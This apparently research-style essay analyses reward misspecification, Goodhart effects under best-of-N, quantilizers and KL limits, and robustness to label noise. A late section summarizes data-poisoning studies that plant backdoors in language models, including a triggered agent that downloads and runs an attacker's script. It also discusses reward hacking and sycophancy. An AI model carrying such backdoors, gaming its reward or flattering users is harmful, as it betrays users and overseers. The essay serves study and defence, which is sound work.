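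The same paper has a more hopeful theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law. The agent maximizes λ times its proxy reward minus its KL divergence from the best uninformed policies, where λ is the optimization pressure. For any positive limit on the number of bits in the proxy, there is a proxy and a positive λ with which the agent does better on average than the contemporary value, provided the uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

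For small λ, the change in true value is roughly λ times the covariance between proxy reward and true reward across those policies. A proxy that correlates even slightly positively with true reward therefore helps at first. The law guarantees that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but it doesn't specify how large the gain is or how to find the right λ. A designer who can't observe true value wouldn't know when to stop increasing λ.

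### Would training produce the bad proxy?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers every proxy that leaves something out, and Marklund and colleagues' bound covers every proxy with too few bits, but each relies on strong assumptions about the world. The other theorems prove only that some proxy, or some pattern of corruption, meets the condition and leads to disaster. In this they resemble the bounds on codes against an omniscient adversary.

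Cross and colleagues note that their results do not show how likely training is to produce a catastrophic proxy. They expect that under a strict test the most natural proxies would be well aligned, and they describe the spiked proxy as not particularly natural. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce, just as analysing a noisy channel requires a noise model. One candidate is a distribution that favours simple functions, since there is evidence that machine learning favours them. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, so the choice of language can make any particular proxy as likely or unlikely as one wants. A usable estimate would need an account of which kind of simplicity training favours.

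The proofs place the error exactly on the worst state, but when most states are bad, a randomly placed error that an optimizer can exploit will usually lead to a bad state too. In the ten-junction example, suppose that a crash at any junction makes the whole state worthless. Only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, of the 1,048,576 states are free of crashes. If one randomly chosen state wrongly gets a score of 1, the agent will cause a crash 94% of the time. If the wrong score is instead a random number between 0 and 1, it beats the best correct score of 0.9 only one time in ten, and the chance of a crash is about 9%.

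Some natural errors are also worse than random ones. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a small reward for something useful only as a step towards a goal. In its example, an agent earns a large reward M for reaching the goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy also gives M/20 for being in the intermediate state, an agent that stays there earns M/20 at every time step. When each attempt at the goal, including the wait, takes much longer than twenty time steps, staying put earns more on average, so the agent never reaches the goal. People could easily make this error when they judge behaviour, since a useful step looks good to them. Finding out how often learned rewards contain it would take empirical study.

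*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a way to study the effects of training on a limited set of requirements. Researchers train a learner on some proxies for the true objective, each with its own loss function, data and acceptable level of loss, then test it on unseen proxies and on new examples of the familiar ones. This is a better test than more samples from a single proxy, because it can show whether the learner has picked up what the proxies have in common. But researchers still have to choose the held-out proxies, and all of them could miss a wrong score on one state in a million.

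## How does the risk grow with the strength of the search?

The theorems about proxies with a single wrong score assume an optimizer with unlimited power, but real systems search less thoroughly. A weaker search can increase the chance of reaching a rare option only by a limited amount, so one can calculate how often it will end at a rare error.

An option is bad if choosing it would do serious harm, and ε is the chance that a single draw from the base distribution is bad. Random tests estimate ε.

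### Three limits on a search

Best-of-N returns one of its N draws, so it can return a bad option only if at least one draw was bad. Each draw is bad with probability ε, so the chance of returning a bad option is at most

N × ε.

For any proxy, even one that an enemy designed, best-of-N returns a given answer with at most N times its base probability. Beirami and colleagues derived the exact probabilities. If F is the chance that a base draw scores no higher than the answer, and G is the chance that it scores lower, the answer's base probability is F − G. Best-of-N returns it with probability F^N − G^N, which is at most N(F − G).

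The quantilizing agent that Everitt and colleagues studied is a version of the quantilizer, another kind of limited search. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in work that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It draws at random from the top share *q* of the base distribution, ranked by proxy score. Every option it can choose becomes at most 1/*q* times likelier, so its chance of choosing a bad one is at most

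ε / *q*.

The third limit is on KL divergence. Suppose a policy stays within K nats of the base distribution and chooses a bad option with probability *b*. Counting only whether an option is bad, and ignoring all other differences, can't increase the KL divergence, so

K ≥ *b* log(*b*/ε) + (1 − *b*) log((1 − *b*)/(1 − ε)).

The right-hand side is at least *b* log(1/ε) minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *b*, and that entropy is at most log 2. Rearranging gives

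*b* ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/ε).

*Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) proves this bound in bits, where log 2 becomes 1, and gives an example showing that it is tight.

These limits differ greatly in practice. The table compares searches with the same KL divergence (about 5 nats) when one option in a million is bad.

| Search | Largest possible chance of a bad choice |
|---|---|
| A single random draw | 0.0001% |
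| Quantilizer, top 0.7% | 0.015% |
| Best-of-400 | 0.04% |
| Any policy within the KL limit | 41% |

A policy reaches the last figure if it chooses a bad option 41% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the base model. This makes bad options 410,000 times more likely, but KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that factor, which is 12.9. Making bad options rarer therefore reduces the risk much less under a KL limit than under best-of-400. If only one option in a trillion were bad, the risk from best-of-400 would fall by a factor of a million, while the risk under the KL limit would fall only to about 20%.

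Training with a KL penalty can produce this worst case, because the exact solution weights options in proportion to exp(U/β). If all ordinary answers had the same score and the bad ones scored about 13.5β higher, training would produce almost exactly the policy that goes wrong 41% of the time. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so it makes the same choice whether a bad answer is ahead by one point or by a thousand.

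The limits also show how far the results of a random test apply to stronger search. If 10,000 random draws contain no bad option, one can be 95% confident that ε is below about 0.0003. Best-of-100 would then choose a bad option at most 3% of the time, and best-of-1,000 at most 30%. A policy with the same KL divergence as best-of-100 could choose one about half the time.

### The million plans again

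If the 1,000 or so plans with wrong scores above 0.9 count as bad, ε is 0.001. These plans outscore all the others, so best-of-N chooses one whenever its sample includes one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

| N | Chance of choosing a wrong plan that scores above 0.9 | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.81 |
| 45 | 4% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.85 |
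| 1,000 | 63% | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.45 |

The bound N × ε is nearly exact here until it approaches 1. At first, a wider search finds better plans faster than it finds errors. The average quality of the chosen plan peaks at about N = 45 and then falls back to that of a random plan.

The bound on the risk keeps growing in proportion to N after most of the benefit is gone. Beirami and colleagues proved that an answer from best-of-N outscores an ordinary answer at most N/(N + 1) of the time. This limit is 91% for ten draws, 99% for a hundred and 99.9% for a thousand, while the bound on the risk grows tenfold at each step. They concluded that N below 1,000 is enough for very good trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence.

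### Sampling from the top

A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of the million plans chooses a wrong plan scoring above 0.9 about 1% of the time, the same as best-of-10. Its plans are worth 0.85 on average, compared with 0.81 for best-of-10, because best-of-10 sometimes draws only mediocre plans.

The guarantee limits average harm as well as probabilities. Suppose the base distribution consists of actions people would take, weighted by how likely they are to take them, and these actions do an average of $1 of harm that the proxy ignores. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 then does at most $10 of this harm on average, and one with *q* = 0.01 does at most $100.

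Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee on expected harm gets a higher score. If a strategy makes some action *t* times likelier than the base distribution, all the hidden harm might come from that action, and the expected harm would then be *t* times the base level. The highest-scoring strategy that never exceeds a factor of 1/*q* gives the top-ranked actions the full factor and all other actions zero probability, which is what a quantilizer does.

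According to *When to use quantilization*, maximizing a weighted sum of the proxy score and similarity to human behaviour may not achieve the same thing, because the system tends to settle on a single action. If there are very many possible actions, the base probability of that action is tiny, so the system makes it far more likely and there is no limit on the hidden harm.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee fails. The guarantee allows actions to be much worse than their scores suggest, but not much better. Suppose half the actions in the base distribution have a hidden benefit of $100 and the other half a hidden harm of $100. The average hidden harm is zero, so the guarantee would limit any quantilizer's expected hidden harm to zero. But if the harmful half has slightly higher scores, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5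 loses $100 every time. If hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although the true goal was to stay up and cover distance. A system trained on this reward with reinforcement learning leaned forward and fell over. In all three tasks, quantilizers beat the systems trained to maximize the flawed reward. However, a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the robot task, with *q* = 0.01. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best human games, so they only approximated the theoretical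 rule.

MIRI notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of base distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. The limit on how much likelier an action can become applies to each decision separately, so ten decisions with *q* = 0.1 could make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times likelier than under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming that costs are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

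A more basic drawback is that all three limits apply to any rare set of options, including excellent ones. If one plan in a million is brilliant, best-of-400 will find it at most 0.04% of the time. A limited search is therefore most useful when the base model already produces good options often enough. It can't both provide safety and find options that the base model would almost never produce.

### When the size of an error matters

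A policy trained with a KL penalty responds to the size of a score, so the probability of very large errors matters. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as *x* grows, the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than exp(−*tx*) for every positive *t*. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* contains a proof that if proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the base model, some policies reach an average score as high as one likes while their KL divergence is as close to zero as one likes. The construction raises the probability of scores above a threshold *t* to *c*/*t*, which adds at least about *c* to the average score. The cost is roughly

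(*c*/*t*) × log(1 / P(score > *t*)).

With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the KL divergence approaches zero as *t* increases. Suppose the chance of a score above *x* is *x*⁻³. A policy that gets scores above a million 0.1% of the time raises its average by about 1,000 or more, with a KL divergence of 0.03 nats, about a sixth of that of best-of-2. If the chance of a score above *x* were exp(−*x*), the same behaviour would require about 1,000 nats.

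If true value V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base model must have almost the same average V. Such policies can therefore get arbitrarily high scores while barely improving V, which the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart.

The proof shows only that such policies exist. The paper conjectures that, with a fixed penalty β, training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence without limit, which might allow true value to grow too. The danger seems greater if developers adjust the penalty to hold KL divergence at a target. A policy could then raise its score by making rare hacks more extreme, and stay at the target by giving up ordinary quality, which would lower the score very little in comparison.

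A second model of optimization keeps only the options whose score exceeds a threshold and raises the threshold indefinitely. Suppose the score is the sum of the true value and an independent error, both normal with variance 1. A score of 8 is then much more likely to come from a value of 4 and an error of 4, with a density proportional to exp(−16), than from a value of 0 and an error of 8, with exp(−32). Selecting for high scores therefore raises both value and error. If both instead have heavy-tailed densities proportional to exp(−√*x*), a score of 100 is less likely to come from 50 and 50, with exp(−14), than from 100 and 0, with exp(−10). High scores then come almost entirely from either value or error. If the error has the heavier tail, they come from error, and the average true value falls back to its level before selection.

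Stronger selection raises true value without limit if true value has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it and have sufficiently light tails. All three conditions matter. In the example of the million plans, the errors have an upper limit, but so does true value, and strong selection finds only errors.

The risk also depends on whether the error is independent of true value. If true value is normal with variance 1 and the error is independent and normal with variance 4, an option with a score of 50 has an expected value of 10, and an option with a score of 100 has an expected value of 20. Selection works here because excellent options can also have large errors in their favour. If the error is removed from every option whose true value is above 1 or below −1, the proxy becomes more accurate, but very high scores then come almost entirely from options with ordinary values and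 large errors, so the average value of high-scoring options can't rise above 1 in the limit.

### Which tails do reward models have?

*Catastrophic Goodhart* reports measurements of two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked approximately normally distributed, and so did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify.

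Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a distribution, so the experiment also used a method for attacking language models to search for high-scoring strings. The best string scored 1.9 points above the chat model's average. But the chat model would almost never write it, and a policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model, for an average gain of about 0.02. These rewards therefore gave nothing like the theorem's enormous scores at small divergence.

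This is weak evidence about other reward models, since a more thorough search might find larger errors. Gao and colleagues saw true value fall under strong optimization, which light-tailed errors would not cause if they were independent of true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes the fall mainly to dependence between error and true value. That seems plausible, because text that fools a reward model is probably unlike ordinary good text in other ways.

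### Is it a catastrophe to end where one started?

In these theorems, the worst result is the base model's average true value. An AI company might conclude that strong optimization can waste effort but can't do harm, and that "catastrophic" is therefore the wrong word.

This is a fair objection to the name, but the reassurance depends on errors being independent of true value and on losses being light-tailed. Without independence, selecting for errors can favour bad options, as when Arbital's agent chose among ten actions and did worse than choosing at random. If the base model's rare mistakes can be arbitrarily bad, the theorem that a policy can get enormous scores with little KL divergence applies equally to losses, so a policy with almost no KL divergence could have an arbitrarily low average true value. Training would lead there only if the proxy rewarded those mistakes.

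The starting point may also be unacceptable. A base model that has learned only to continue text may give harmful answers, and training against a reward model is meant to improve on it. Marklund and colleagues argue that for a system powerful enough to change the world, a result unrelated to what people want could itself be a disaster.

Later work has dropped the assumption of independence. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied how the correlation between proxy and true value changes among the highest-scoring options. As the tail of the error becomes heavier relative to that of true value, this correlation falls from useful to zero, then becomes negative. When it is negative, more optimization lowers true value, sometimes without limit. The proofs cover particular families of distributions.

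Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues showed in 2025 that limiting chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence bounds the gap between proxy and true reward, provided the two have some minimum correlation under the base policy. Chi-squared divergence averages how many times likelier each option has become, over the new policy's choices and without taking logarithms, and subtracts 1. It therefore rises sharply when a rare option becomes much more likely. A policy with the same chi-squared divergence as best-of-400, about 199, could choose a one-in-a-million bad option at most 1.4% of the time, compared with 41% for a policy with the same KL divergence as best-of-400. But the base policy must already be capable, because the limit also rules out large increases in the probability of rare good options.

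### Why true value rises and then falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain the turning point geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. In a world with finitely many states and actions, a policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's total reward depends only on how far its point lies in that direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ.

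Training moves the point in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward also rises until the point reaches a face of the polytope. The point can't go through the face, so it slides along it in whichever direction still increases the proxy, which may reduce the true reward.

For example, let the proxy point due east and the true reward point 60 degrees north of east. Each unit of movement east adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. Suppose the search then reaches a wall and follows it, moving 0.6 east and 0.8 south per unit. The proxy still gains 0.6 per unit, but the true reward loses about 0.39 per unit.

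Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues. A fall is not inevitable, because the true reward may keep rising along every face. Karwowski and colleagues ran about 30,000 trials in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, with proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the trials.

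The geometry leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose a designer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. Along the wall in the example, the proxy gains 0.6 per unit instead of 1, so the path is 53 degrees away from the proxy's direction. The true reward may be up to θ further away, and it could fall if the total exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when θ is more than 37 degrees. In general, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below

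sin(θ) × (the length of the proxy's reward vector).

The rule stops training at the wall when θ is 60 degrees, because the sine is 0.87, but training can safely continue when θ is 30 degrees, where the sine is 0.5.

The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. It loses reward because it guards against the worst possible true reward within the angle θ. When it stops training, more training would still have increased most of the true rewards that the designer can't rule out. A code designed for an omniscient adversary similarly gives up rate to correct error patterns that random noise almost never produces. The rule's guarantee also fails if the real angle is larger than θ.

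### Can anyone locate the turning point in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can predict the point at which optimizing a proxy becomes harmful. Nobody can write true value as a formula, so nobody knows how the tail of the proxy's error compares with the tail of true value. The paper also argues that harmful optimization is a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because the error can grow in the many ways that a proxy leaves unconstrained. It recommends limiting optimization well before the danger point, through early stopping or by restricting what the model can represent.

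This argument also applies to the early-stopping rule, because the rule requires a bound on the angle, and without some access to true value that bound is a guess. It applies to Goldilocks' law too, which guarantees that a helpful amount of optimization pressure exists but doesn't identify it.

The argument is weaker where people can judge results as they go. Karwowski and colleagues point out that designers could estimate the angle with an expensive but reliable method, such as expert judgement. Designers could also increase the pressure gradually and check a sample of results at each step. Someone who examined a hundred plans chosen by best-of-100 would find about ten with wrong scores above 0.9, and could go back to a narrower search.

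Such checks work only if people recognize a bad result when they see one, the harm is reversible, and bad results are common enough to appear in the sample. Rare disasters may not meet the last condition. Suppose one option in a million is disastrous and the proxy ranks it highest. Best-of-400 would then choose it about once in 2,500 decisions, and a check of 100 decisions would miss the problem 96% of the time.

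## Do errors in the training data act like random noise or like chosen errors?

Many errors in a learned proxy come from the examples that people supply. A labeller may click the wrong answer by accident, consistently prefer answers that only look better, or try to corrupt the model. Learning theory has a gap like the one between random and adversarial channels, and it shows why these cases differ.

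### Labels flipped at random

In the standard theory, a learner sees examples drawn at random, each labelled by an unknown rule, and must guess the rule. The guess's error *a* is the share of new examples, drawn in the same way, that it mislabels. *Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1987) added random noise to this setting by flipping each label independently with probability *r*.

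Consider a candidate rule that is wrong on a share *e* of cases. It disagrees with a noisy label if it is right and the label flipped, or if it is wrong and the label did not flip. The rate of disagreement is therefore

(1 − *e*)*r* + *e*(1 − *r*) = *r* + *e*(1 − 2*r*).

The true rule disagrees with a share *r* of the labels, and as long as *r* is below 1/2, every worse rule disagrees with more. So the learner can pick the candidate with the fewest disagreements. It needs enough examples to tell the true rule's disagreement rate of *r* from the rate of *r* + *a*(1 − 2*r*) for a rule that is wrong on a share *a* of cases. Chance fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the number of examples, so the number needed grows as 1/(1 − 2*r*)². The learner needs about 6 times as many examples as with clean labels if 30% of labels flip, and 100 times as many if 45% do.

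At *r* = 1/2 no number of labels is enough, because every label is then a fair coin toss, as the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains. The capacity of the binary symmetric channel falls to zero at the same point. When *r* is near 1/2, the capacity is about 0.72 × (1 − 2*r*)² bits, so the number of labels the learner needs is roughly inversely proportional to the information each one carries.

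The learner does not have to know *r*, because Angluin and Laird showed how to estimate it given only that it is below 1/2. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computation, although they gave a fast method for one important class of rules.

### Examples that an opponent chooses

Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied a harsher model, malicious noise. Each example is genuine with probability 1 − *r*. Otherwise, an opponent who knows everything about the learner chooses both the input and the label.

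Suppose two possible rules agree except on one kind of input, which makes up a tenth of all cases. The learner receives 11,000 examples, and the opponent controls 1,000 of them. About 1,000 of the 10,000 genuine examples are of the disputed kind, with correct labels. The opponent's examples are all of the disputed kind too, but with the opposite label. The learner has about 1,000 examples supporting each rule, and would have the same data if the other rule were true and the opponent had attacked that one. It can only guess, and a wrong guess mislabels a tenth of all cases. A larger sample doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

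If the same share of labels had flipped at random, only about 100 of the 1,100 labels on the disputed kind would be wrong, and a majority vote would give the correct answer. The opponent succeeds by concentrating its errors, as it did against the repetition code, and by imitating a legitimate alternative, as a blind adversary does on a channel that flips more than half the bits.

In general the opponent can hide the truth about a share *w* of cases if *r* = (1 − *r*)*w*, which gives *w* = *r*/(1 − *r*). To guarantee an error below *a*, the corruption rate therefore has to be less than

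*a* / (1 + *a*),

or about 9% for *a* = 0.1. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, this limit holds for any non-trivial class of rules and any number of examples. The paper also proves that the number of examples needed rises steeply just below the limit. If the corruption rate falls short of the limit by Δ, the learner needs at least on the order of *a*/Δ² examples.

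The learner can halve its worst-case error on the disputed cases by answering them at random, because it is then wrong on half of them whichever rule is true. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* used this idea for one family of rules, and *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that half of *r*/(1 − *r*) is the best achievable error under malicious noise.

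| Share of bad examples | Random flips: extra examples needed | Random flips: lowest error | Opponent: lowest error | Opponent, learner may randomize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 56% | 0 | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 178% | 0 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 525% | 0 | 42.9% | 21.4% |

So a learner can make up for random noise with more examples, but no number of examples will recover the accuracy lost to an opponent who chooses the errors. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that with random flips a learner can reach any desired accuracy, while under several adversarial models its error essentially cannot fall below the noise rate.

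### Human feedback as a channel

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models feedback as a noisy channel with two stages. What a person wants first becomes a judgement, and the judgement then becomes a visible signal, such as a choice between two answers. Each stage passes on a limited amount of information, so the capacity C of the whole channel is at most that of the lower-capacity stage. Cao expects that stage to be forming the judgement more often than reporting it.

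Suppose that there are M equally likely things the person might want, and that acting on the wrong one costs at least *l*. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how often anyone can identify one possibility among M from a given amount of information. It gives a lower bound on the expected loss:

*l* × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M), with C in bits.

With 1,024 possibilities and feedback that carries 4 bits, the system acts on the wrong one at least half the time. Reducing the error rate to 10% would take at least 8 bits.

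The number of labels does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot bring the loss below the bound. But in the theorem, the system acts on one signal about one target, and each training example has its own target. A hundred independent judgements about the same target could supply up to a hundred times as much information, which would lower the bound. The bound therefore applies to wishes that a system has to read from a single piece of feedback, and much less to values that stay the same across thousands of comparisons.

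The paper also proposes an explanation for reward hacking. It divides what a model learns from its training data into information about what people wanted and information about everything else in the feedback, including noise and biases. The feedback channel's capacity limits the first kind. Once a model has extracted it, further training can only fit quirks of the channel, such as labellers' preference for answers that agree with them. Cao calls this overfitting to the channel and considers it consistent with reports of reward hacking and of sycophancy, where models tell users what they want to hear. The explanation is plausible, but the paper reports no experiments and does not measure the capacity of any human judge.

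Like Shannon, Cao assumes a memoryless channel, in which examples are independent and the feedback on each depends only on that example. A labeller may be biased in this model, but nobody studies the data set to place errors where they would do the most damage. The paper's lower bound on the loss would still hold if an opponent chose the errors, because an opponent can only reduce the information that gets through. The matching upper bound would not, because it needs training data drawn independently from the same source as the cases the system will face.

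### When people are wrong in the same way

Taking a majority vote among more labellers removes random slips but makes shared mistakes worse. Suppose that, on some pairs of answers, each labeller independently has a 60% chance of choosing a flattering answer over a better one. The majority of 101 labels is then wrong about 98% of the time. Because each label on these pairs is more likely to be wrong than right, the learner converges on the opposite of the truth. If such pairs made up 5% of the data and the other labels were perfect, 97% of all labels would still be correct.

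These errors all occur on flattering answers, so they aren't random, even though nobody chose them. A policy that optimizes the reward model can therefore learn to flatter.

A designer who knew how people misjudge could correct for it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do, depends on this kind of knowledge. It assumes a behavioural model of how preferences lead to actions. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often but not always. The Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models is its two-option case.

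Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how wrong the behavioural model can be before the inferred reward is far from the true one. Because two reward functions can be numerically very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders, Skalse and Abate used a distance from 0 to 1 that is 0 exactly when two rewards rank every policy the same way. They call an assumed model robust if the inferred reward is guaranteed to lie within a chosen distance of the true reward, whatever the true reward is.

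Their first theorem gives the exact condition for robust inference with models that recover the right ranking when their assumptions hold. People must behave exactly as the assumed model predicts for someone with slightly different preferences, so a roughly accurate model of behaviour isn't enough. They conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can produce very large errors in the reward.

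For example, someone who is almost indifferent might pick option A over option B 50.5% of the time. A slight habit of picking whichever option comes first could turn that into 49.5%. This change of one percentage point reverses the inferred preference, so a system that simply maximizes the inferred reward will always choose B. The mistake does little harm here because the person hardly cares. It would do more harm if a strong optimizer could push the same reversed preference to extremes that nobody had compared.

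The theorem is a worst-case guarantee over every reward function under consideration, so it doesn't show how large the errors usually are. Knowing more about what people could plausibly want shrinks that set and can make the inference safer. Learning the behavioural model from the same data is harder. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both the reward and the behavioural model from one data set. For example, a person who keeps choosing flattering answers may enjoy flattery or be fooled by it, and the choices look the same. Telling these apart takes other evidence, such as asking people again after they have checked the facts.

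### How little poison is enough

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training examples, usually to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger. The largest models trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents were 0.00016% of their data. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger,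 increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

This is consistent with the formula for malicious noise, under which such a tiny share of corruption could force only a tiny average error. Ordinary inputs never contain the trigger, so the average error barely changes and random tests of the finished model miss the backdoor. The clean data has no examples with the trigger to counteract the poisoned ones, which may be why the amount of clean data matters so little.

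The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor varies widely. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), whose trigger is the length of the input, reached 91% average success with 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples. *SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden tool calls in an AI agent across 161 training runs. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

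Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German on 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Their explanation is that every poisoned example has both the name and the number task, so the poisoned data alone give the model no reason to connect German with the name. The ordinary lists show the task without the name, so the name becomes the cue for German.

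The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed reward hacking, and each had a system prompt telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. When they made up only a fifth of the data, the rate was 15.7%. Testing the poisoned examples by training on them alone would therefore have revealed almost no problem. The number and share of bad examples can be poor guides to their effect, which depends on the rest of the data.

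Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor from early training survives the later stages that turn a model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) tested this by poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training corpus, then training the models on clean data to act as command-line agents. The trigger was a file path containing the name of an AI company, and the planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's script. The 4-billion-parameter agent did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of general ability.

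A rarer trigger, a string of unusual characters, worked on only 10.5% of prompts at 4 billion parameters. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, that trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. So a few hundred documents may be enough to teach a model to produce gibberish, but there is no evidence yet that so few can reliably teach it a harmful action that survives later training.

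The attacker in this experiment knew nothing about the model's design, the training recipe or the rest of the data. The best error-correcting codes withstand an attacker who knows that little, but only because someone designed their redundancy for that purpose. Training data has no such design, and the attacker can choose a trigger that nothing else in the data bears on.

Preference data is also vulnerable to chosen errors. *SAFER* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which poisoning 0.5% of preference pairs planted a backdoor, and flipping 0.3% of the labels, selected for their effect, was enough to manipulate a model. If 0.3% of labels were flipped at random instead, a learner would need about 1% more examples, according to the formula for random noise.

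A poisoned preference doesn't always show in behaviour. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes training two models directly on preference pairs, 10% of which were poisoned. The trained models assigned the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative on 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack had only limited success when the models wrote their own answers. This may be because such training raises an answer's probability only relative to the alternative's, so the preferred answer can remain unlikely. Further optimization against a proxy with the same preference might make that answer likely, though the experiment did not test this.

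## What have experiments on reward models measured?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against proxies of many sizes, using both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and measured the effect on true value with their gold reward model. The proxy score rose throughout, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and let the gold score of the base model's answers average zero. Two formulas fitted the results:

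best-of-N: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the gains are gone at twice that distance, or four times the peak's KL divergence. If the peak came at 5 nats, which corresponds to best-of-400, the gains would vanish at 20 nats, which would take over a billion draws per answer. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger KL divergences because each training step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Its gold score falls more gradually and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

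Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000. They then ran the experiment with N up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the outcome.

As the number of parameters in the proxy grew, β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked higher. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance on held-out pairs. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would do about equally well under best-of-1,000, even if one was accurate because of its size and the other because of its data. This gives some support to random tests, at least for a search of that strength.

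Policy size mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. These results cover only two sizes, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimized answers become unlike the ones the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it long after extra length has stopped helping. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the same general explanation, that strong optimization moves a policy into regions that the proxy's training data barely covered.

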